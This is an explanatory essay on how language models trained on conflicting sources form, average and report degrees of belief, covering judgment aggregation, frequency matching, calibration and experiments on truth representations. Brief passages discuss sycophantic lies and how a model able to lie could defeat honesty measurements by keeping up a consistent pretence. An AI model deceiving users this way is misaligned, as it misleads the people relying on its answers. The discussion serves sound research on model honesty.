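# How a language model trained on contradictory sources should form and report beliefs

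## The problem: many authors, one answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text and then produces its own, usually in answer to a question. A great many people wrote the text it learned from, and they disagreed about many things, but the program gives one answer at a time, in one voice. How it should get from the disagreement to the answer is partly an engineering question. It is also an instance of an older problem called judgment aggregation, which is how to combine many people's judgments into a single set.

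Combining sources is hard, even when each one makes sense on its own. A source is any author, publication or site whose statements reach the model, in training or in a question. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example with three experts and three claims about the year 2050. Claim p is that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will exceed the equivalent of 650 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Claim q is that the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice. The third claim is "if p then q".

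| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Expert 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Expert 2 expects the gas but denies that it would melt the ice. Expert 3 agrees that the gas would melt the ice but does not expect the gas. Every row of judgments is consistent except the last. Two of the three experts accept p, two accept "if p then q", and two reject q, even though q follows from the other two claims. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma, and impossibility theorems show that many other rules for combining judgments run into it too. A language model that took the most common view on each question from its training text could end up with the bottom row, even if no author had contradicted themselves.

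### How a language model learns

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a language model as a function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and returns the estimated probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher".

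The function is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining sets these parameters. Engineers feed the network text, mostly from the internet, and have it predict each token from the ones before. The less probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, the larger the penalty. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over the whole body of text. The network learns facts this way, because storing something about France helps it continue "Paris is the capital of". But the procedure never checks whether a sentence is true, so where an author made a mistake, it rewards the network for predicting that mistake.

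Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining. In a widely used version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. The raters can reward helpfulness or brevity. They can also reward truthfulness, which matters a good deal in the dispute over whether models have beliefs.

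### Why the training text contradicts itself

Even *Wikipedia*, which is edited about as carefully as any large body of free text, contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 statements at random from the English edition, used a search system to flag 44 as possibly inconsistent, and confirmed by hand that 23 of those contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3 per cent of the sample, plus or minus 1.7 points, and the true share is probably higher because the system misses some contradictions. The open web is worse. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) reports an experiment that found conflicting evidence in Google's results for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions.

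Many of these contradictions are simple errors. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a *Wikipedia* table dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. More than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected were numerical, and 42 per cent of those were off by exactly one, typically in a date.

Other contradictions don't come from mistakes. People would disagree about whether animals should have legal rights even if every source had the facts right. Facts also change. An article that names Andy Jassy as chief executive of Amazon Web Services was correct when its author wrote it, but Matt Garman took over the post in June 2024. Novelists write false sentences without claiming they are true, as Arthur Conan Doyle did when he wrote that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. Some people lie, such as a restaurant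 owner who posts a review praising his own food under a customer's name.

These cases call for different treatment. The wrong date needs correcting, and the old article needs a date attached. The fake review deserves no weight, the detective story needs no change, and the dispute over animals may have no right answer. In pretraining, they are all tokens to predict. Surrounding words often reveal the genre or date, and a network can learn to use these clues, but nobody has labelled the sentences for it.

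### What counts as a belief

Keeling and Street describe three main ways to measure how strongly a model "believes" a claim. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or read the probability it assigns to "yes".

The last of these needs some repair, because "yes" competes with "sure", "indeed" and any number of evasions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a ratio:

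degree of belief in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Here P(assent) is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes to "Is it the case that p?", and P(dissent) is the total for no. If assent gets 0.56, dissent 0.14, and the remaining 0.30 goes to changing the subject, the degree of belief is 0.56/0.70, or 0.8. Keeling and Street object that the ratio ignores "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to p. Hofweber and colleagues exclude these hedges deliberately, because whether a hedge fits the strength of a belief is a separate question, which one can ask only after measuring the belief without the hedges.

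Counting answers can also mislead, because the count depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program draws from it. Suppose a model puts 0.8 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no" at temperature 1. At temperature one half, each probability is squared and the results are rescaled, so "yes" comes up about 94% of the time. The model's apparent conviction has risen by 14 points with no change to its parameters. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the whole distribution at the temperature the developers used in training, typically 1, but they see no guarantee that the count then tracks a belief.

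Wording also affects the probabilities a model gives. A claim and its denial should get probabilities that sum to one. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested both versions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 2,304 situations from a simulated exchange of opinions, and the sums averaged 1.18. Two other small models also failed when the alternatives were as simple as a red token or a blue one. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 set-ups, some with recent commercial models, by giving each one a new piece of information and asking how likely a hypothesis now was. When "Someone said that" introduced the information instead of "Here is something else you learned", the probability moved less in the expected direction in 13 of the 15, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but the effect of the answer format is harder to defend. When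 Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, answers at the extreme ends of the scale became rarer in every set-up, in one of them by 39 points.

Stronger models do better within a single conversation, where *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found them mostly coherent. But the probabilities they gave in separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the alternatives sum to one. So a degree of belief is best understood as the probability a model gives to a claim when asked in a fixed way, because the number means little unless the way of asking is specified.

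Researchers disagree about whether the number measures a belief in any fuller sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) distinguishes inflationists, who are ready to ascribe mental states to language models, from deflationists, who are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models genuinely have intentionality, the property that makes a thought about something. On this view, a model's words could refer to Paris without the model having Paris in mind. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive.

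Hofweber and colleagues raise a subtler doubt, which applies even if a model's internal states represent the world. The standard of correctness for a belief is truth. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but she would be mistaken to believe it. After pretraining alone, the standard for a model's internal states is how well they help predict the training text, and a false representation that predicted the text better would meet that standard better. These states are therefore not beliefs. Fine-tuning can change this, since raters who reward truthful answers select internal states for their contribution to truth. Deliberately choosing true text for pretraining might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the case for fine-tuning has a weak point, because raters reward what they think is true.

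Hofweber and colleagues say that people ought to be consistent because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. A pretrained model learns from text that is full of contradictions, and if its task is to match that text, it is hard to say what it would be doing wrong by contradicting itself.

Another approach looks at behaviour instead of standards of correctness. If a single number per question predicts what a model will do across many different tasks, it is useful to call that number a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments. They collected 16 responses on each of 500 cases per domain. Three were judgments of probability and 13 were decisions, some of them equivalent but worded differently. For example, a model should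 respond the same way to "act if the probability exceeds one third" as to a bet that wins two points or loses one. They inferred one hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, and simply asking for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power. Weak models did much worse. For instance, they often demanded better odds when the prompt called the decision a bet.

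Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic can accept all of this. Their result also doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues' argument, since a state could guide behaviour very predictably and still come from matching text. But the behavioural sense of belief matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, and on the evidence so far, capable models have degrees of belief in that sense.

### Consistency, calibration and honesty

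A model is consistent if the claims it accepts can all be true together. It is calibrated if a fraction x of the claims to which it gives probability x are true. It is honest if what it tells the user about a claim (its report) matches its degree of belief, whether or not the belief is true.

A model can meet some of these standards while failing others, as the example of the three experts shows. Suppose a model gives the experts equal weight and so assigns 2/3 to p, 2/3 to "if p then q" and 1/3 to q. It does this for 300 forecasts with the same structure, and each expert turns out to be entirely right in a different 100. Then p is true 200 times, the conditional is true 200 times and q is true 100 times, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also honest, because it tells users exactly these probabilities. But if it accepts whatever it considers more likely than not, it accepts p and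 "if p then q" and rejects q in all 300 cases.

Its probabilities are probabilistically coherent, meaning they obey all the rules of probability, because they are an average of three possible states of the world. Coherence is therefore a weaker requirement than consistency among the claims given probabilities above one half. A model can also be coherent but useless. Imel and Qi point out that a model that answered 0.5 to everything would pass their test perfectly. It would even be calibrated over any set of claims that included each claim's denial.

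A model can be calibrated and consistent without being honest. Suppose it believes each of ten unrelated claims to degree 0.7, and seven of them are true. Its beliefs are calibrated and it accepts nothing contradictory, but if it calls all ten claims certain, it misleads its users ten times. Conversely, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that a decision-maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not fit together as probabilities.

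Testing whether a model is honest requires measuring what it believes separately from what it reports. If the only evidence of its belief is what it says when asked, the test cannot detect a difference between the two. Hofweber and colleagues concede that their ratio would not work for a model able to lie. Smolin and Wilder get a second measurement by inferring the belief from the model's other decisions, though a model that kept up the same pretence in all its decisions would defeat that too. Calibration cannot replace a separate measurement of belief because, as Keeling and Street recall from earlier work, a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

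### Conflict in the prompt and conflict in the training text

Models also encounter contradictions after training, in the prompt, which is the user's text plus any documents the system fetches. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a common division of conflicts into three kinds. A pasted article may name Garman as chief executive while the model's parameters make Jassy the more likely answer. Two pasted articles may disagree with each other. Or the parameters may hold both names, so that without an article the answer may depend on how someone phrases the question.

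A user can at least see who wrote each source in a prompt, and can delete one and ask again. But earlier models did not always adjust their confidence when the text in a prompt was contradictory. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 science questions with a supporting passage, then added sentences that contradicted half of it. The model's average stated confidence stayed at about 94 per cent, and its accuracy at about 84 per cent.

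Conflict inside the parameters is harder to study. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created some deliberately. They invented a thousand people with two biographies each, identical except for one detail such as the university, and a thousand more with a single biography, then trained GPT-2 XL, an older model, on all of them. They trained a comparison model on the same people without the contradicting biographies. They then measured each model's provisional answer layer by layer. In both models, the answers became steadily more certain up to layer 40. In the last few layers, the comparison model's answers became nearly certain, while the other model's became less certain as some of the probability shifted to the rival university.

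In Llama-3.2-1B, researchers switched the answer in 62 per cent of the invented cases they tried by copying the activity of one layer from the comparison model. With real facts, including ones that change over time and ones people dispute, the best such copy switched the answer in 42.5 per cent of cases.

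## How next-word training averages its sources

When Pham and colleagues trained a network on two biographies that named different universities for the same person, its last layers divided the probability between the two universities because of the loss used in pretraining.

### What the penalty rewards

For each prediction the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Suppose the words "The title of Duke of Châtellerault dates from" occur 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "1515" and 30 times by "1492", and treat each year as one token. The network sees the same words each time, so it has to give the same probabilities each time. If it gives p to 1515 and the rest to 1492, its average penalty, known as the cross-entropy, is

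L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The average penalty there is 0.61, using natural logarithms. If a network gave the majority date a probability of 0.9, its average penalty would be 0.76, because the penalty on each of the 30 exceptions would be 2.3. If it gave each date a probability of 0.5, the average would be 0.69.

The same holds for any number of continuations. Write q(t) for the share of occasions on which token t follows the context, and p(t) for the network's probability. Then

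L = −Σ q(t) log p(t) = −Σ q(t) log q(t) + Σ q(t) log(q(t)/p(t))

The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so the network cannot change it. The last sum, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q. It is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ q(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), is at most Σ (p(t) − q(t)), which cannot exceed zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The divergence is zero only when p(t) = q(t) for every token, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies of the text. This is called frequency matching, because the model gives each claim the probability with which the training text asserts it in that context. A claim usually takes several tokens, but a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a network that matches the frequency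 of every token also matches that of the sentence.

Real training only approximates this. As Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) point out in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, a context longer than a few tokens appears at most a handful of times in natural text. There is often no frequency to copy, so the network has to predict from similar contexts. Which contexts it treats as similar depends on what it has learned.

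### A sum over sources

The frequency in the text is itself an average over the people who wrote it. If each passage has one source, the rules of probability give

P(claim | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(claim | source)

with the sum running over all the sources. (Strictly, the last term should also depend on the context, since an author may write differently on different occasions.) This is a linear pool, a weighted average of the sources' probabilities. Here P(claim | source) is how often the source asserts the claim when it takes up the question, and the weight P(source | context) is the probability that this source wrote the passage. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to the source's share of the text multiplied by how likely it is to write such a context.

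Suppose the training text about the claim that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis comes from three kinds of source. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Share of the text | Probability of asserting the claim | Likelihood of writing "Doctors say that" | Weight after "Doctors say that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Newspapers | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
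| Medical handbooks | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

With no clue to the source, each source's weight is its share of the text, and the model gives the claim a probability of 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.415. A model that rounded this to yes or no would deny the claim. After "Doctors say that", the products of share and likelihood are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.28, gives the weights in the last column, which raise the claim's probability to about 0.73. A folksier opening such as "My gran always told me" might have likelihoods of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which would lower the probability to about 0.25.

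A model can give opposite answers to differently worded questions without any change in its parameters or any failure of training. Different people write the text that follows each wording, so predicting the same answer for both would be a mistake. This may also partly explain why, as Imel and Qi found, the probabilities of a claim and its denial don't sum to one. If a model gives the claim a probability of 0.73 under one wording and the denial 0.75 under another, the sum is 1.48.

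The weights don't account for reliability, so the table would be the same if the forums were right and the handbooks wrong. They depend on how much text each source contributes, even if some of it is copied. If a few websites copied every forum post once, the forums' share of the text would rise from 70 to 82 per cent and the claim's probability would fall from 0.415 to 0.33, although the copies add no evidence about knuckles. "Doctors say that" helps in this example because careful writers happen to use the phrase more, but a seller of joint supplements can use it too.

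The average also doesn't give each person equal weight. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) treats a model's probability of "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree with a statement. The study compared 35 models with 2,046 people on 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", with which 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed. For the best model, the correlation between how widely the imaginary and real populations shared each statement was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between groups of humans. Some gap would be expected if prolific writers count for more than people who write little, but many of the models had also been fine-tuned, which could have contributed to it.

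### Calibrated to the text

A model that matches frequencies is calibrated in the sense that, of the continuations to which it gives probability x, a share x turn up in the text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how this can extend from tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose that, for some set of questions, a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on one answer to each question, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" together, but the text gives that answer only 60 per cent of the time. A simple adjustment that moves some probability away from an answer whenever confidence in it is 70 per cent would then lower the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that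 are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. They were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematical questions, as the theory predicts, because a model can't anticipate an answer it hasn't worked out yet. Models fine-tuned to produce answers that people prefer were often overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of the same contrast in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less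 so afterwards.

Training on text calibrated the models in these experiments to the facts in the answer keys only because text and answer keys mostly agree about trivia and school mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its answers differ from what people usually write. Suppose that on each of 100 such questions, 80 per cent of the text repeats the misconception. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text would give each misconception a probability of 0.8. Those probabilities fit the text perfectly, but they are not calibrated to the facts, because all 100 claims are false and calibration would require 80 of them to be true.

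### An experiment with invented authors

The averaging is hard to check directly on internet text because nobody knows what each author believes. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by inventing the authors. They used an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than" among 200 tennis players. Each invented author ranked some of the players by height, so its beliefs were consistent by construction. It then wrote short texts that stated only what it believed, often as arguments such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, so a is taller than c."

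Betz and Richardson built 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. The societies differed in how much of the ranking their members shared, and in half of them an author could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart in his ranking. Each society produced 101,000 texts, split equally among its members. For each society they trained a new T5 network, which learns both to fill in missing words and to continue a text. The derivation above applies to both tasks. To measure a belief, they hid the relation between two players and read off the probability the network gave to "taller".

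They compared these beliefs with the society's vote ratio for each claim. The vote ratio is the average of the authors' scores, where an author scores 1 for asserting the claim, 0 for denying it, and 0.5 for having no view or being unable to express it. The network's beliefs were close to the vote ratios when nearly all the authors had a view they could express. The gap was much larger when many did not, particularly in small societies.

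Frequency matching predicts that gap. If one author in five says a is taller than b and the other four never mention the pair, the vote ratio is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6, because each silent author counts as half a vote. But silent authors add no comparisons to the text, so every sentence that compares a with b says a is taller, and the penalty is lowest at a probability of 1. Another finding was that most networks were overconfident, meaning that their beliefs lay nearer 0 or 1 than the vote ratios did. An accurate reading of the text would produce at least some of that confidence. The exceptions were networks trained on many authors who disagreed strongly, which were underconfident.

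Betz and Richardson then tested the networks on sets of three claims that can't all be true, such as "a is taller than b", "b is taller than c" and "c is taller than a", checking whether each network's degrees of belief broke a rule about transitivity. The worst networks broke it in about one case in five. Networks broke the rule more often when the vote ratios of their own society also broke it more often, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude, for lack of another explanation, that the networks contradict themselves because they average judgments claim by claim, and so fall into the discursive dilemma, like the majority of the three climate experts. In a follow-up with the same language, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), they again found that networks trained on consistent texts were globally inconsistent. In both studies, further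 training on texts the networks wrote themselves reduced the problem.

### Where the contradictions come from

There is good evidence that next-word training averages its sources, but averaging alone doesn't produce incoherent probabilities. An author with a complete ranking describes one possible world, so an average over such authors is coherent for the same reason that the average of the three climate experts was. This holds even if some authors have more weight than others, provided each author has the same weight on every claim.

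The rule that Betz and Richardson used is stricter than probability. It comes from fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree, and it says that the two lowest degrees of belief in such a set of three must not add up to more than 1. Their example of a violation is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, where the two lowest add up to 1.2. Probability theory asks only that the three together not exceed 2, because at most two of the claims can be true at once, and these add up to exactly 2. Ten consistent authors can produce them:

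| Authors | Ranking, tallest first | a taller than b | b taller than c | c taller than a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| Share saying yes | | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

No one could make a sure profit by betting against a bookmaker who set odds from the bottom row. Even a model that rounds its beliefs to yes or no can break the rule without contradicting itself. For example, with six, three and one authors in the three rows, the shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The two lowest add up to 1.1, which breaks the rule, but the majority view, that b is taller than c and c is taller than a, is consistent. Whenever a model accepts all three claims, each is above 0.5, so the rule is broken. One in five is therefore an upper limit on how often those networks would have accepted all three claims of a set, and the true rate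 may be much lower.

The argument still holds when authors have no view on some players. Scoring the missing comparisons at 0.5 assumes that an unranked player is equally likely to be taller or shorter than everyone the author ranked, which is again an average of possible worlds. So in the societies whose authors could state everything they believed, the vote ratios were coherent no matter how often they broke the rule.

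Contradiction has to enter in some other way, and rounding is one, as the climate forecasts showed. A model in effect rounds whenever it samples at a low temperature, which usually improves its answers. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every source is equally likely to have supplied any answer, a model that matches the average of its sources and samples from it unchanged can never do better than the best source, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At low temperature, the model's answers are close to a majority vote of the sources, which can beat every one of them if their errors are scattered.

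Researchers tested the theory on chess by training networks on the games of weak players from a public archive. Networks trained only on players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass those players, probably because their moves varied less. A good chess move is useful whatever the model would have played in another position, but claims have to fit together. The same vote that removes scattered mistakes from individual claims can leave a set of claims that no author would accept.

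Contradiction also arises, even without rounding, when the weights on the sources differ from claim to claim. Suppose one author believes that a is taller than b and b is taller than c, and writes only about those two pairs. Another believes that c is the tallest and a the next, and writes only that c is taller than a. Each author is consistent, but a network that matches the text perfectly gives probability 1 to all three claims. At most two of the claims can be true together, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 2, but here they add up to 3.

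Something like this happened in the societies whose authors could compare only nearby players. Such an author says that the tallest player is taller than the 40th, and the 40th taller than the 80th, but never compares the tallest with the 80th. If the two stated comparisons are scored as 1 and the missing one as 0.5, the scores are incoherent, because the first two comparisons imply the third. Betz and Richardson found more violations, other things equal, when the texts left out consequences of what their authors believed. Web text probably has the same gaps on a much larger scale, since people write about what interests them and leave out what seems obvious. The wording of a question has a similar effect, because it changes which sources the question resembles.

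Finally, the network may fit the text badly. Zucchet and colleagues find that disputed contexts are the hardest to fit. Their theory implies that a context with k equally likely continuations takes about k times as much of a network's capacity as one with a single continuation. They trained a small network on text generated from known frequencies, and among contexts that occurred equally often, its errors grew with the number of likely continuations. Most of the error was probability assigned to words that never followed the context. They saw the same trend when they compared a model of one billion parameters with a larger one from the same family, using the larger model's predictions in place of the unknown true frequencies. A yes/no dispute has only two continuations, so the effect should be mild. And since this kind of error flattens a distribution, it can't explain why most of Betz and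 Richardson's networks were overconfident, though it might help explain the underconfident ones.

Betz and Richardson mention a real model, XLM-Roberta, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Few authors are likely to have written that Paris is north of Warsaw, so a poor fit to the training data seems a likelier cause than disagreement among the sources. Betz and Richardson say their experiment doesn't settle how much of the inconsistency in models trained on natural language comes from averaging.

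### The persona hypothesis

Reliability could still affect the weights indirectly if reliable sources write alike. A context that resembles their writing would then shift weight towards all of them, even on subjects the context doesn't mention. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* to explain why simple classifiers could tell true statements from false ones from a network's internal activity, when nobody had labelled the training text for truth. They suggested that the network groups truthful authors into a "persona", identified by shared features such as a formal style, and uses it to predict what such authors would say. The idea builds on earlier suggestions, which *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) traces to 2022, that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever might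 have written a text.

Joshi and colleagues gave questions from TruthfulQA to Alpaca, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A classifier given only the network's activity on the question, before Alpaca answered, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with a score of about 65 per cent, better than guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent. The training and test questions were unrelated, so Alpaca could hardly have learned the test answers from the training answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't make its answers more truthful.

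The gain may not come entirely from truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn that pattern. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. But fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent.

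Joshi and colleagues also ran a more controlled test using arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might be 5 to a truthful author and 1 to an untruthful one. A label at the start of each equation named its author. In one version of the training text, some authors were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different mix of operators. The researchers then tested the network on operators it had never seen a given author use. After training on the first version, the network gave true answers for the truthful author and false ones for the untruthful author. After training on the second, it showed no clear pattern and even tended to give false answers for the author who had been truthful most often. The network's activity contained both the true and the false result whoever the author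 was, which suggests that it computes both and then selects one. But real authors aren't labeled, and the experiment made both answers equally easy to compute.

Later work has found that a shared style isn't necessary. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. They trained small networks on pairs of facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality, in which either both answers were right or both were random. If half the pairs are right, a network that ignores the first fact can give the right answer to the second a probability of only about one half. A network that checks the first fact can give the right answer a probability near one if the first answer was right, and spread its probability over many answers if it was wrong.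 This lowers the training loss, so training favours keeping track of truth. In a typical run with 99 per cent of the pairs right, the network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Replacing two true sentences before a factual statement with false ones made the right completion about four and a half times less likely. When they pushed the network's activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the right completion tended to become more likely again, even after false sentences. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, events marked as certainly false occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance, but these labels record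 whether an event took place, so a strike accurately reported as called off would be marked false.

In the small networks, "true" meant only the answer that the training text gave most often for a subject. A network that learns this signal gives more weight to sources that agree with the majority on other matters. This helps when the majority is usually right and the source is a crank. But when a specialist corrects a popular error, the network counts the correction as false and gives less weight to whatever the specialist says next.

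Networks also probably lack a single signal for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or logic, work on most other kinds but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A classifier trained on all the kinds together does well, so some general signal exists alongside narrower ones. Training after pretraining makes the network represent sycophantic lies even less like the other kinds.

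None of these mechanisms helps when nothing in the text distinguishes the sources. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that a frequency-matching model prefers the right answer exactly half the time if every problem appears once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, in the same format. If a model does better than that, the reason must lie in the errors themselves and how hard they are to learn.

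## When the correct claim gains an advantage in training

In *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether networks favour the right answer more than its frequency in the training text would explain. The networks had 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters and were trained on mathematics problems, with half the solutions correct and half wrong.

A program generated the problems, which covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and wrote a step-by-step solution to each. Nothing in the text marked a solution as right or wrong. One problem was to simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which comes to 2x + 15. In some training texts the errors were random, so the solution to this problem might have a mistake in its last step and give 2x + 11, while the next solution might be missing a minus sign. In others the errors were coherent, meaning that wrong solutions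 to the same type of problem all followed the same false rule. For example, the rule might be to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3 × (2x + 5) always became 6x + 5 and the answer was 2x + 5.

### One right answer, many wrong ones

Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer doesn't show whether training favors truth. Krestnikov relied on this test at first, and with random errors the right answer usually won. It would have won even if training gave truth no advantage, because a problem has one right answer and many wrong ones.

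Suppose half the solutions are right and the other half are spread equally over N wrong answers. A network that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N. With ten wrong answers, each gets 0.05. The right answer is then more likely than any one wrong answer, with 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent, of their combined probability. For N wrong answers, the share is N/(N + 1). This effect is called mass splitting, where "mass" means probability. The network still gives half its probability to wrong answers.

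The remedy is to compare the right answer with all the wrong ones together. Because a program made the errors, Krestnikov could list every wrong answer it might have produced for a problem and calculate

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong 1) + … + P(wrong N))

For a network that matches frequencies, this share is 0.5/(0.5 + N × 0.5/N), which equals 0.5 for any N. A share above 0.5 therefore means that the correct answer has an advantage beyond its frequency. When the wrong answers follow a coherent rule, each problem has only one, so the simple comparison was already fair.

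### What the networks preferred

With random errors, the right answer's share in a network of 86 million parameters was 59.0 per cent, nine points more than frequency matching predicts. Measured against a single wrong answer, its share was 77.6 per cent, and it outranked that answer in 87.4 per cent of problems. These simpler comparisons therefore made the advantage look three to four times as large as it was. Every problem in that training text appeared with both a right and a wrong solution. The share was almost the same, 59.4 per cent, with a text in which each problem appeared with only one solution.

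The advantage also held when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct answer a 20 per cent share, but the network gave it 36 per cent.

Results from smaller networks are harder to interpret. On the text with both solutions, the share was 18.6 per cent at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1 per cent at 26 million, but this isn't evidence that these networks learned to favour wrong answers. A network that can't do the algebra puts probability on wrong answers anyway. Krestnikov checked this by training networks on correct solutions only, for which the share should be 100 per cent. It was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters and 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million.

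The measure could also overstate the preference for truth, because it counts only the wrong answers on the list. A network that has to spread its probability over many errors may put some of it on strings that never occur in the text, as Zucchet and colleagues found for contexts with many continuations. That would raise the right answer's share without making it any more probable, and could account for part of the nine points.

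The advantage disappeared when the errors were coherent. For the main false rules, the share was close to 50 per cent at every network size, after adjusting for the false answers being slightly shorter. The table shows the larger networks' results on problems that were not in their training text.

| Errors in the training text | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
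|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Error depends on one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

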